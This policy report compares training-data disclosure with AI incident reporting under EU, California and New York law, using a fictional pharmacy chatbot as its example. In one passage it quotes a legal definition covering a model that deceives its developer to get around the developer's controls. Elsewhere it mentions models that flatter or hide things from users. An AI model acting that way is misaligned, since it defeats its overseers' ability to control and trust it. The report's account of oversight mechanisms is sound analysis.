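# Disclosing how AI systems were built and disclosing the harm they cause: which serves public oversight better?

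## What are the two kinds of disclosure, and what is each for?

AI disclosure is the release of information about an AI system to people outside the company that built it. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York now require two kinds. Development disclosure covers how a company made a system: where the training data came from, how the company processed it, which training methods and code it used, and what standing instructions the finished product runs on. Incident disclosure covers a particular event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did.

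Both kinds of disclosure are supposed to serve public oversight, the work of regulators, courts, journalists, researchers and citizens in finding, explaining and correcting what developers do wrong. A developer is the organisation that trains a model and offers it to others (EU law says "provider"). A deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use, and it is often a different company. Each tends to lack information the other has, and the public usually starts without either's information. *Information Flow*, part of an AI accountability report by the NTIA, a US government telecommunications agency, gives the example of an employer that screens job applicants with an AI tool and cannot tell whether the people in the training data resemble its own applicants. Development disclosure would help that employer. The report also describes the developer of an image generator, which would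 benefit from incident disclosure because it needs to hear about harmful incidents and later adaptations to do anything about deepfakes.

### How developers build a model

Much of the debate concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The well-known chatbots run on them. Building such a model takes roughly three steps.

In pre-training, the developer gathers an enormous amount of text, often with images and computer code, and has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment. After each prediction, a program compares it with the real continuation and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right answer slightly more likely. Most of the facts a model can reproduce come from this step.

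After pre-training, a model can continue text fluently but is a poor assistant, so developers train it further on example conversations and feedback. People or other models rate different answers to the same question, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of answers that score well more likely. This later training affects the model's manner as well as its skill, including how often it refuses requests and how confident its answers sound.

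Deployment is when somebody puts the model to use. The developer or deployer builds a product around it and adds a "system prompt", which is a set of instructions the model receives before every conversation. They may also connect the model to a search engine or a company's own documents. These additions don't change the model's weights, but they can change much of what users see.

### What each kind of disclosure contains

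*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores how much AI companies reveal, provides a detailed checklist for development disclosure. Of its 100 items, 34 concern the resources and methods that go into a model, and 12 of those deal with acquiring data. A company earns credit for naming its five largest sources in each of several categories: public datasets, records of how people use its own products, licensed material, new material from paid workers, and synthetic data, which a model or other program generates. If the company collects web pages automatically, it should name its crawler and explain how site owners can opt out. It should also disclose what it paid for licensed material and what instructions it gave to the people who wrote or labelled data.

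Developers rarely train on raw data. They remove duplicates and filter out pages they consider worthless or harmful, so the checklist also covers what the company did to the data, why, and how. Other items cover the size of the collection and its mix of languages and subjects, the stages of training and the aim of each, and whether the company has released code that others could use to train and run the model. The rest cover computing power, energy, water, cost and staffing. Wan and colleagues list standing instructions among the items on how people use a model. For oversight, these instructions fit better with training methods, because somebody writes them in advance and they affect every later conversation.

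The best-known legal form of this disclosure is the training data summary, which EU law and California's AB 2013 require developers to publish. It is what the NTIA calls "push" information, meaning that the developer sends it out. Outsiders can also try to "pull" information from a developer, for instance with a membership query, a yes-or-no question about whether a given work or record was in the training data.

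Incident disclosure has a looser shape. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared reporting frameworks from the European Commission, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, an intergovernmental body) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. All three ask when the event happened, which system it involved, what caused it and what harm followed. They differ a good deal in the detail:

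- On the system, the Commission mainly wants to identify the product, down to its version number. The OECD asks how people were using it and how autonomously it ran. CSET asks for technical documentation, including datasheets, and so reaches some way into development disclosure.
- On the cause, the Commission at first asks only what went wrong and what the likely reason is, and leaves the definitive answer to a final report. The OECD wants the reporter to say from the outset whether the system was the direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether human error or deliberate misuse played a part.
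- On the harm, the Commission looks narrowly at users. The OECD also asks about other groups, such as children or businesses.

A full account would include what the company did to stop the harm and make up for it. The Commission's form is vague on this point because its "end date" could mean the day somebody fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

Sidhu and colleagues trace part of this variation to a disagreement about what incident reports are for. A report that has to support a causal analysis needs to be longer than one that only flags an event for investigators. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists the policy goal among seven choices in designing a reporting system, along with who reports to whom, whether reporters may stay anonymous and what happens after a report comes in. The public collections of incidents are less detailed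 than any of the official forms. They depend on press coverage and voluntary submissions, and Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that they lack the activity logs and system details an investigator would need.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The most widely used vocabulary comes from an OECD paper, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which distinguishes incidents from hazards by whether harm has happened. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" such harm.

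The OECD counts a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, as a hazard, but not every hazard is a near miss. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist, that is an incident. If it stops just short of the cyclist, that is a near miss. If its cameras work badly in fog but nobody has yet driven it in fog, that is a hazard but not a near miss.

The two kinds of disclosure can overlap. Perset and Aranda observe that building a system can do harm before anybody uses it, for example when a developer infringes copyright by training on proprietary material. In such a case, the list of training data is itself evidence of an incident.

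Legislators have mostly drawn narrower categories. Under Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" involves harm such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The definition excludes near misses. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the term "critical safety incident", which applies to frontier developers, whose models exceed a computing threshold set in the two laws. The term covers four types of event. One, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

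### Information that belongs to neither kind

Companies also publish pre-release test results and safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company will watch for and what it will do if a model poses them. Wan and colleagues put such tests in a separate group of items about the model itself, between the items on how developers build it and those on how people use it. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), which sorts 831 proposed measures against AI risks, likewise keeps system documentation, risk disclosure, incident reporting and governance disclosure under separate headings. Test results record what a model did under controlled conditions, and a framework records what a company intends to do. An investigator may well want both, but the comparison here covers only development disclosure and incident disclosure.

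### One chatbot, two files

Suppose a fictional developer, Northmere, trains a general-purpose model, and a pharmacy chain uses it to run Tilly, a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A 71-year-old woman asks whether she can take an over-the-counter painkiller with her blood thinner. Tilly's answer is yes. The woman takes both for a week and goes to hospital with internal bleeding.

Northmere's development file would list a web crawl, a licensed set of medical reference books, millions of questions from public health forums and synthetic conversations between patients and pharmacists. It would describe the filters and might mention that the raters in later training tended to prefer short, confident answers. The pharmacy chain would have to supply the standing instructions, since it wrote them, including a line about not sending customers to the counter unless they ask. The file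 would contain nothing about the woman, and Northmere could have finished it a year before she typed her question.

The incident file would give the date of the conversation, the date the chain learned of it, the version of the product, the text of the answer and the injury. The entry for suspected cause might be a single line about a missed drug interaction. The entry for remedy would record that the chain had switched off questions about combining medicines. The file would probably not include the forums or the raters.

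If a second customer got the same answer and happened to check with a pharmacist, that would be a near miss. The line in the standing instructions was arguably a hazard from the day the chain wrote it.

### What an overseer has to do

Oversight of a case like Tilly's involves five tasks:

- Detect the harm. Somebody outside the companies has to learn that the woman was in hospital because of a chatbot, and preferably how many others were.
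- Explain it. The wrong answer could come from bad forum posts, from training that rewarded confidence, from the standing instructions, or from some mixture of these.
- Assign responsibility between Northmere and the pharmacy chain, and perhaps to a supplier of data.
- Compare developers. A regulator with limited staff, or a pharmacy choosing a supplier, needs to know whether Northmere's models make this mistake more often than its rivals' models do, or whether Northmere took less care.
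- Get the fault corrected, in Tilly and in any other product that runs on the same model.

One of these tasks can be done without the others. The pharmacy chain fixed its own chatbot without anyone having explained the error, and an insurer's chatbot built on the same model may still produce it. Different people also tend to do these tasks. For example, a journalist may detect a harm that only a court can hold someone responsible for. So a disclosure that is useless for one task can be very useful for another.

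### Why publishing information may not be enough

Heald (2022), writing about government in *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency*, treats the difference between events and processes as the central distinction. Event transparency means reporting results, normally on a fixed timetable and sometimes after a crisis. Process transparency means disclosing how an organisation works, which Heald divides into procedures and operations. For example, British universities publish their rules for marking exams (procedures), but not the marks each examiner gave to each script or how the exam board settled disagreements (operations).

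Incident disclosure only partly corresponds to events, and development disclosure to processes, because Heald counts inputs as well as outcomes as events, and training data is an input. Northmere's rule for filtering web pages is a procedure, while its decision to keep a particular health forum after a staff member raised doubts about it is an operation. A law could therefore require Northmere to disclose a complete list of its data and its filtering rules, and the disclosure could still contain nothing about the decision that mattered.

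Heald also separates nominal transparency, where an organisation complies with the rules on paper, from effective transparency, which needs an audience able to find, understand and use the information. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes what that audience has to do within a six-step cycle: a government creates a disclosure rule, organisations release new information, users take it in, users act differently, the organisations notice, and the organisations respond. The cycle can fail at any step. A response may also fail to serve the rule's purpose, as when shoppers read food labels and switch to biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat.

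Fung, Graham and Weil's model case is Los Angeles County, where restaurants must post a hygiene grade in the window (*What Makes Transparency Work?*, 2009). Diners see the grade when they are choosing where to eat, and restaurants can see when they lose customers. The 2004 paper contrasts this with the reporting of medical errors in American hospitals, where it was hard to define an error and most patients ignored the published report cards and relied on their doctor or family.

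The theory suits some AI disclosures better than others. Fung and colleagues had in mind comparable facts published at regular intervals, and a training data summary in a standard format comes close to that. Incident reports are filed when something goes wrong, and many go only to an authority. In those cases, the user in the cycle is an official, who may have the power to order a change without waiting for customers to leave.

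Scholars of science and technology object more fundamentally that seeing inside a system is different from holding it to account. Exposure does little to a company that can safely ignore it. Code and data show a system as it was on one day, but developers keep changing it, and engineers with complete access to a model sometimes cannot say why it produced a given answer. On this view, investigators should examine the software, staff, customers and commercial pressures together. An investigator who had all of Northmere's training data might still not learn that the pharmacy chain had cut its counter staff a month earlier, so the woman had nobody to ask.

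## What do developers publish about their training data and methods?

If Northmere offered its model in both California and the European Union, it would have to publish two accounts of its training data. California's AB 2013 has required one since 1 January 2026. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act has required the other since 2 August 2025, although the EU could not enforce it for the first year. The two laws require much of the same information. The main difference is that California gives developers a list of topics and lets them choose the format, while the EU gives them a form to fill in.

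### California's list of topics

AB 2013, now section 3111 of the California Civil Code, covers generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. A developer must post documentation about its training data on its website before it makes a system available to Californians, whether paid or free, and again before each substantial modification. This applies to systems released since 1 January 2022. The law exempts systems that serve only security or the operation of aircraft, and military systems that only federal bodies can use. It gives no general exemption to small companies or developers of freely downloadable models (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

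The law lists twelve topics, which fall into four groups:

- Where the data came from: the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when the collecting took place, and when the developer first used them.
- What the data consists of: the number of data points, their types, and whether the developer used synthetic data.
- Its legal status: whether it includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent, whether it includes personal information, and whether it includes aggregate consumer information.
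- What the developer did with it: how the datasets serve the system's purpose, and whether and why the developer cleaned or changed them.

Six of the twelve items begin with "whether", so a developer can answer them with a yes or no. A company that trained on a million copyrighted novels would give the same answer to the copyright question as one that trained on a single copyrighted photograph.

The law requires all this in "a high-level summary", a phrase it doesn't define, as the legal news site Conventus Law notes. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the bill through the legislature from its introduction in January 2024. Early revisions broadened it to cover personal information, dataset statistics and changes to datasets. Opponents then objected that the bill was technically doubtful, defined its terms vaguely and did too little to protect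 trade secrets. As a concession to them, committee amendments lowered the requirement from "a description" to "a high-level summary".

Lobbyists also argued that revealing training data could hurt competition. The Senate version let developers give the number of data points in general ranges and added exemptions, including the one for aircraft. Later amendments narrowed the bill to generative AI. Lobbyists also called the words "but not limited to" too vague, but the law still contains them. On the whole, the changes kept the list of topics but reduced how much developers have to write about each one.

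AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. Popular AI reports that an Assembly committee identified California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely way to enforce it, and that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance. It is unclear how much detail the state could demand. In defending the law against a suit by xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, the state's lawyers have argued that the law requires only high-level descriptions.

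### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic posted

All three companies have posted disclosures, which Shen and colleagues compared. OpenAI's short document covers its systems together and lists public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. According to Popular AI, it dates the start of data collection to around 2018. OpenAI also says that it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its datasets and that users can opt out of having their data used.

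Google's statement is about as brief and covers even more, with a single text for all its generative AI services, from advertising and Pixel phones to Search, YouTube and Gemini. Google is more open about the data's legal status, writing that its datasets "may include or reference material" under copyright, trademark or patent, and that some contain aggregate consumer information "and/or personal information". But by using "may" and "and/or", Google doesn't clearly answer whether the datasets contain protected material or personal information.

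Anthropic's document is the most detailed of the three. In it, the company tries to address every topic on the list and partly describes how it acquires and processes data. But Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three documents is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to change how companies train their models.

If Northmere published a disclosure like OpenAI's, the company would mention public, licensed and synthetic data but leave out the health forums. The pharmacy chain could have guessed everything the disclosure contained.

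### The EU's form

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is stricter. Providers must complete the template for every general-purpose AI model they place on the EU market, including open-source models. They must publish the summary by the day of release, on their own website and wherever else they distribute the model. If they later train the model on more data, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

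The summary has to cover data from all stages of training, including the later training on examples and feedback. It doesn't have to cover material that a finished product looks up while answering a question, such as the pharmacy chain's own leaflets.

In the first part of the form, providers identify themselves, the model and any earlier model they built it on. They also give the latest date of data collection, the languages in the data and, for each medium, which of three size bands the data falls into. Text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

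| Medium | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | over 1 billion |
| Audio and video, each | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | over 1 million hours |

These bands are very wide. A model at the top of the middle band for text was trained on 10,000 times as much text as a model at the bottom, and the highest band has no ceiling. The Commission also chose not to require developers to disclose the mix of sources, so nobody could tell from Northmere's form whether health forums supplied 1% of its text or 30%.

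The second part deals with the sources themselves, and the detail required varies a great deal from one to the next:

- Public datasets: the provider must name and link every "large" one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public datasets it used for that medium. At most 33 datasets can pass that threshold. A general description is enough for the rest.
- Datasets licensed from rightsholders: the provider states whether it has any and which media they cover. It doesn't have to name the seller or the price. The Commission's reasoning is that the rightsholders already know, because they signed the contract.
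- Other private datasets: the provider names them only if their use is already public knowledge, and otherwise describes them in general terms.
- Web pages the provider collected itself: the provider names its crawlers, the programs that fetch the pages, and explains how they treat paywalls and requests to stay away. It also gives the dates of collection, the kinds of sites and a list of domain names.
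- Data from users: the provider states whether it trained on people's conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and describes those services.
- Synthetic data: the provider names any model on the market that generated it and describes any other model it used.
- Everything else, such as scanned books or answers rated by paid workers: a description in prose.

The domain list is the most specific item on the form and must contain the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If Northmere were a large company and had collected pages from two million sites, it would list 200,000 of them. An illustrator's small personal website would probably be among the other 1.8 million. The Commission recommends but doesn't require that providers answer when such a person asks whether they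 used content from a particular site.

A provider can also avoid most of the list, because it covers only pages that the provider or someone acting for it collected. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, counts as a public dataset, so a provider that uses it only has to give its name and a link. If Northmere had taken its forum posts from Common Crawl, it wouldn't have to name the forums anywhere.

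The third part covers how the provider respected rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining under EU copyright law, and what it did to remove illegal content, such as terrorist propaganda. It explicitly excludes choices made to improve a model's abilities, such as using a filter that keeps forum posts because they sound authoritative.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections and fine providers that don't comply up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it does not go through the data work by work to see whether a particular work was included.

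The Office used the new powers within weeks, sending providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests were headed "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than that. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Euractiv broke the story in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told it that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, got additional questions. The Office has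 also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models.

The European Commission says the Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and that this would not change in August. A provider with a thin summary can therefore expect the Office to discuss it with them before imposing a fine.

### How good the EU summaries are

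The best evidence on quality comes from a group centred on the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) broke the form down into 242 separate checks, such as whether the provider gives its name and whether it gives its contact details. The evaluator scores each check 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if missing or unusable, then multiplies the score by a weight for importance. The calculation leaves out checks that don't apply.

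The checks feed into two grades, one for transparency and one for usefulness. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade reflects whether people can obtain the document and understand it well enough to act on it. The evaluators averaged the results within each section of the form, then across sections, and converted the final average into a letter from A to F. One person scored each summary and a second checked the scores.

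The evaluators work from the published documents, so a grade mostly measures how well a provider filled in the form, and a well-written falsehood could score highly. A provider can also get a good grade because the questions are easy. Bria AI, whose image model uses only licensed data, did very well partly because the form requires so little information about licensed data. The overall grade averages all the sections, so a provider that leaves out its domain list loses marks in only one.

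In January 2026 the search found only five documents to grade, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss public consortium, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A file that accompanied Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%, though it was unclear whether Microsoft meant it as a summary. Microsoft answered the question about scraped public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

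The start of enforcement brought many more summaries. In the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the typical grade was C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. By early December, the Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a table the researchers keep up to date, listed 80 summaries. They had graded 64 and were still working on the rest. They had also found no summary for 46 models that seemed to need one, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. That list is preliminary, and some of the missing summaries may exist on pages nobody has found. The Lab came across several summaries by accident, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act.

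| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus) | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

Of the 64 graded summaries, 27 received a D+ or lower for usefulness and only 11 received a B+ or higher. Most of the high grades went to small companies and publicly funded projects. Anthropic, which posted the fullest document in California, scored no higher than OpenAI and slightly lower than Google.

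The Lab's notes from August show why large companies lose marks. No provider had filled in the part of the form for listing the domains it crawled. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summary did not list the sites it had scraped. Most providers named Common Crawl without saying which of its dated versions they had used, so nobody could look up which pages were included. Mistral did not name its crawler, and site owners need the name to block it. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content, without saying whether it did.

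Some gaps have a more innocent explanation. The Commission lets a provider write one summary for several models if the contents would be identical, and a model built on an earlier one needs a summary of only the extra data. GPT-5.6 Sol may lack a summary because OpenAI regards it as a variant of GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one. The Lab intends to treat such cases as separate models, based on its own reading of the rules.

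Heald's distinction between nominal and effective transparency fits these results well. The number of published summaries rose from five in January to 39 in August, plausibly because of enforcement, but most of the new ones contain little that a reader can act on. Their quality may also improve, since the AI Office is already investigating whether the summaries comply, according to the Lab.

### Training methods

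A model depends on its training methods as well as its data, but the public disclosure duties barely cover methods. Neither AB 2013 nor the EU form clearly requires a developer to publish its training stages, the aim of each stage or its code. California requires developers to report on data cleaning and processing, and the EU requires them to describe data from human raters, but neither requires them to disclose what they told raters to reward. If Northmere's raters preferred short, confident answers, Northmere could comply fully with both sets of rules without mentioning that preference.

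The Commission deliberately limited what the form discloses, stating in its notice that the form protects commercially sensitive information about "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models".

EU law requires developers to write much of this down, but the public doesn't get to read it. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The Act's Annex XI sets out the contents, including the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is meant to optimise, how the provider obtained and selected its data, and how much computing power it used. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's guide for providers, advises them to have this documentation ready, along with their copyright policy and the information they must give to companies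 that build on their models, and to prepare for requests for access to the model itself.

So the pharmacy chain would be entitled to some technical information from Northmere, and the AI Office could ask for nearly everything. A journalist would have the public summary. Developers of open-source models are mostly exempt from keeping the technical file, unless their model poses systemic risk, but they still have to publish the summary.

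### What developers volunteer

Some companies publish more about training than any law requires. In January 2026, Anthropic released a new constitution that explains how it wants its Claude models to behave and why. The company uses the text in training. OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation.

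These documents give outsiders a standard for judging a model. If the model flatters its users or hides something from them, a critic can point to the passage that this behavior contradicts. But the documents only state what the company wants. They don't include the training examples or the ratings, and they can't show how well the training worked. A constitution for Northmere's model might well call for care with medical questions even while the company's raters kept rewarding confident answers.

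Developers at the other extreme release nearly everything. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the consortium behind Apertus published the model's weights, data and training code. This is rare even among models described as open. Many companies let anyone download a model's weights, which is enough to run and adapt it, but don't release the data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

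Downloadable models can still score well on a broader test of documentation. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the AI Act's documentation requirements. The average was 27 points out of 42, and the larger Apertus model came first with 38. Microsoft's Phi-4 tied with seven other models for third place with 31, although the Dublin group gave its training data file a D and an F. A developer can evidently document a model quite well while revealing very little about its training data.

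### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest comparison is the index by Wan and colleagues, whose checklist the previous section used to define development disclosure. The newest edition, from December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 items, each worth one point. Seven companies submitted their own reports at the researchers' request. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public information, partly using an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand. Each company could then respond and disclose more.

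The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The five companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a bad score but have little reason to earn a very good one.

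The fall in scores since 2024 probably overstates how much less companies disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the researchers changed the items and set a higher bar for several of them. Fewer companies also took part. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier, and companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher. Some of the decline is real, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't.

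Most companies score poorly on disclosing where their training data came from and what it contains, as they did in the two earlier editions. Scores vary widely, and a company's business model seems to matter. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the resources behind their models. xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their data, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

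Companies are about as secretive about what happens after a model's release as they are about how it was built. Wan and colleagues rank how people use the models and the resulting economic effects among the most opaque topics in the index, alongside training data and computing power. As a group, the 13 companies disclosed little or nothing about their models' effects on society. IBM is again an exception, because its score of 95 means it missed only five items in the whole index. Companies can therefore publish both kinds of information, at least if they have customers like IBM's.

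*Silent Updates* (2026) looked more closely at what providers disclose when they change a model that people are already using. Nine providers averaged 44% of the available points. OpenAI came first with 62%, and Meta came last. OpenAI's training data summaries, however, get a D+ for usefulness, so companies can rank quite differently depending on what is measured.

The index mostly captures what companies chose to publish, because it came out before any of the largest developers had released an EU summary. A high score does not show that a company complies with the law. IBM has the best score, yet the AI Accountability Lab lists four of its newer Granite models as missing summaries.

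The index also has far more items on development than on incidents. Twenty of its 100 items concern training data, while only two cover whether a company discloses incidents involving its model, one for security and one for misuse.

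## What can outsiders do with information about how a model was built?

An author can't find out from a training data summary whether her book was in the data, even if the developer fills in the form carefully. A regulator who only wants to know whether the developer removed duplicates might find the same summary adequate. Shen and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to decide what a disclosure is for and then ask for the information that purpose requires. They call the mismatch between the two in current law the "specification gap".

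### Five levels of disclosure

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures about training data into five levels. At the lower levels the developer writes about the data, and at the higher ones outsiders get some access to it.

- Dataset documentation: what the data contains and what the developer did to it. This covers its size, the kinds of sources, any personal or copyrighted material, and the cleaning and filtering.
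- Supply chain documentation: how the developer got the data. This covers when and from whom it collected the material, whether people consented, its licences and contracts, and who labelled the data and for what pay.
- Membership query: an outsider submits a web page, a book or a piece of code and gets a yes or no.
- Sample: the developer releases part of the data, or the instructions it used to generate synthetic data.
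- Full access: outsiders can examine everything the developer used for a stage of training or testing.

They then match each purpose to the lowest level that would serve it.

| Purpose | Question | Minimum disclosure | What present law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Does the data include personal information? | Dataset and supply chain documentation | A yes or no in California |
| Privacy | Does it include mine? | Membership query | Nothing |
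| Copyright | Did the developer license its data? | Supply chain documentation | Brief answers in California and the EU |
| Copyright | Is my work in the data? | Membership query | Nothing |
| Data quality | Did the developer use varied sources and clean them? | Dataset and supply chain documentation | A high-level summary in California |
| Data quality | Does the data represent the people the model serves? | Large random sample or full access | No access for outsiders |
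| Test contamination | Did the developer keep test questions out of the data? | Dataset documentation | Nothing specific |
| Test contamination | Is this test question in the data? | Membership query | Nothing |
| Data workers | Did they earn fair pay, and was any of it forced or child labour? | Supply chain documentation | Nothing on pay or conditions |

Researchers compare models on standard sets of questions. If those questions were in a model's training data, a problem called test contamination, the model can score well by reproducing the answers.

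Current law mostly requires only documentation. Shen and colleagues found no law that requires developers to answer membership queries, which ask whether a particular item was in the training data. Only such an answer would help someone asking about her own work or records. The closest measure is the European Commission's recommendation that providers answer questions about particular websites. The EU sets a higher standard for data in high-risk systems, such as those in health care and criminal justice. That data must be "sufficiently representative", but an auditor could judge this only from a large sample or the whole dataset.

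### An illustrator's question

Suppose an illustrator has posted 40 bird drawings on her website. Northmere releases an image generator whose wrens look uncomfortably like hers, and she wants to know whether the company trained it on her drawings.

Northmere used over a billion images, some of them under copyright, according to its dataset documentation. Someone who has made pictures of wrens can't tell from that description whether hers were included.

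The supply chain documentation is a little more useful because it gives the name of Northmere's crawler and the months it ran. She can search her website's visitor log for that name. A visit would mean that Northmere fetched her pages, although its filters might have removed the drawings afterwards. If there was no visit, Northmere could still have got the drawings from someone else's collection.

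With a membership query, she would submit the 40 drawings and get an answer for each. Artists can already do something like this for LAION-5B, an open dataset of links to images, by searching for their work on a website called Have I Been Trained. Matulionyte's *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* mentions that website and a similar tool from The Atlantic for authors whose books are in a pirate library. Most datasets have no such tool.

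A sample would probably not help her. If all 40 drawings were in the data and Northmere published a random 1% of it, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%.

Full access would in principle settle the question, but she would have to search a billion images. Matulionyte notes that large rightsholders can pay for the expertise this takes, but most individuals can't. The record for each image often gives a web address but not the author's name or the licence. If a fan had reposted her picture of a wren without crediting her, a search for her name wouldn't find it.

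The membership query is the least demanding level of disclosure that answers her question, if Northmere is truthful. But a yes wouldn't prove that the company broke the law. In the United States, whether it did depends largely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. If training on her drawings is fair use, knowing about it gives her no claim.

### Why a "no" is hard to check

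If Northmere says no, the illustrator can try to make the model reproduce her drawings, but she would learn very little from failing. Researchers distinguish memorisation, where a trained model's weights retain enough of a work to reproduce it, from regurgitation, where the model outputs the work. A model can memorise a work without regurgitating it, and even deliberate attempts to extract training data recover only some of that data.

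A close copy of one of her drawings in the output wouldn't show where Northmere got it, because the same drawing may appear on her website, on a fan's blog and in a shop that sells prints. The copy therefore couldn't disprove a claim that the company had never collected from her site.

It is also unclear what counts as being "in" the data. Shen and colleagues mention a US court that allowed copyright owners to inspect OpenAI's training data. An inspector would probably search for exact runs of words, and so would miss a paraphrase, a translation or a copy full of typos. A developer could exploit this by altering texts slightly and then accurately reporting no match.

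Outsiders can also make the opposite error and conclude that a developer trained on a text when it didn't. Even a verbatim copy of a text isn't proof that the developer trained on the original. Shen and colleagues cite research in which language models completed passages word for word by piecing together fragments, although none of the passages' own word sequences were in the training data.

A complete check would have to establish that the developer used all the data it lists and left none out. Statistical tests can help with the listed data, because models tend to predict text from their training data better than comparable new text. They help much less with omissions, because the checker has to guess what is missing before testing for it. No test of a model can show whether people consented to the use of their data or how much the labellers earned. A regulator would normally learn of a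 false statement about consent or pay only if a worker, a data seller or a customer complained.

Shen and colleagues suggest some technical remedies, all of which need more research. Our illustrator could hide a faint statistical pattern in her drawings before posting them and later look for traces of it in Northmere's images. The pattern would have to survive Northmere's data cleaning. A developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its dataset before training and then prove that each step of training used only that data. But changing one letter of a text produces a completely different fingerprint, so fingerprints can only identify exact copies. They may be more useful for dates and other records than for the works themselves.

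### Wrongs that cause no visible incident

Even with these weaknesses, development disclosure can expose wrongs that incident disclosure probably never would, because people harmed by a developer's data collection may have no reason to suspect it. Matulionyte gives the example of Clearview AI, which trained a facial recognition system on billions of photos from social media and other sites. The people in the photos would not have noticed, but authorities in the United States, Europe and Australia found that the practice broke privacy laws.

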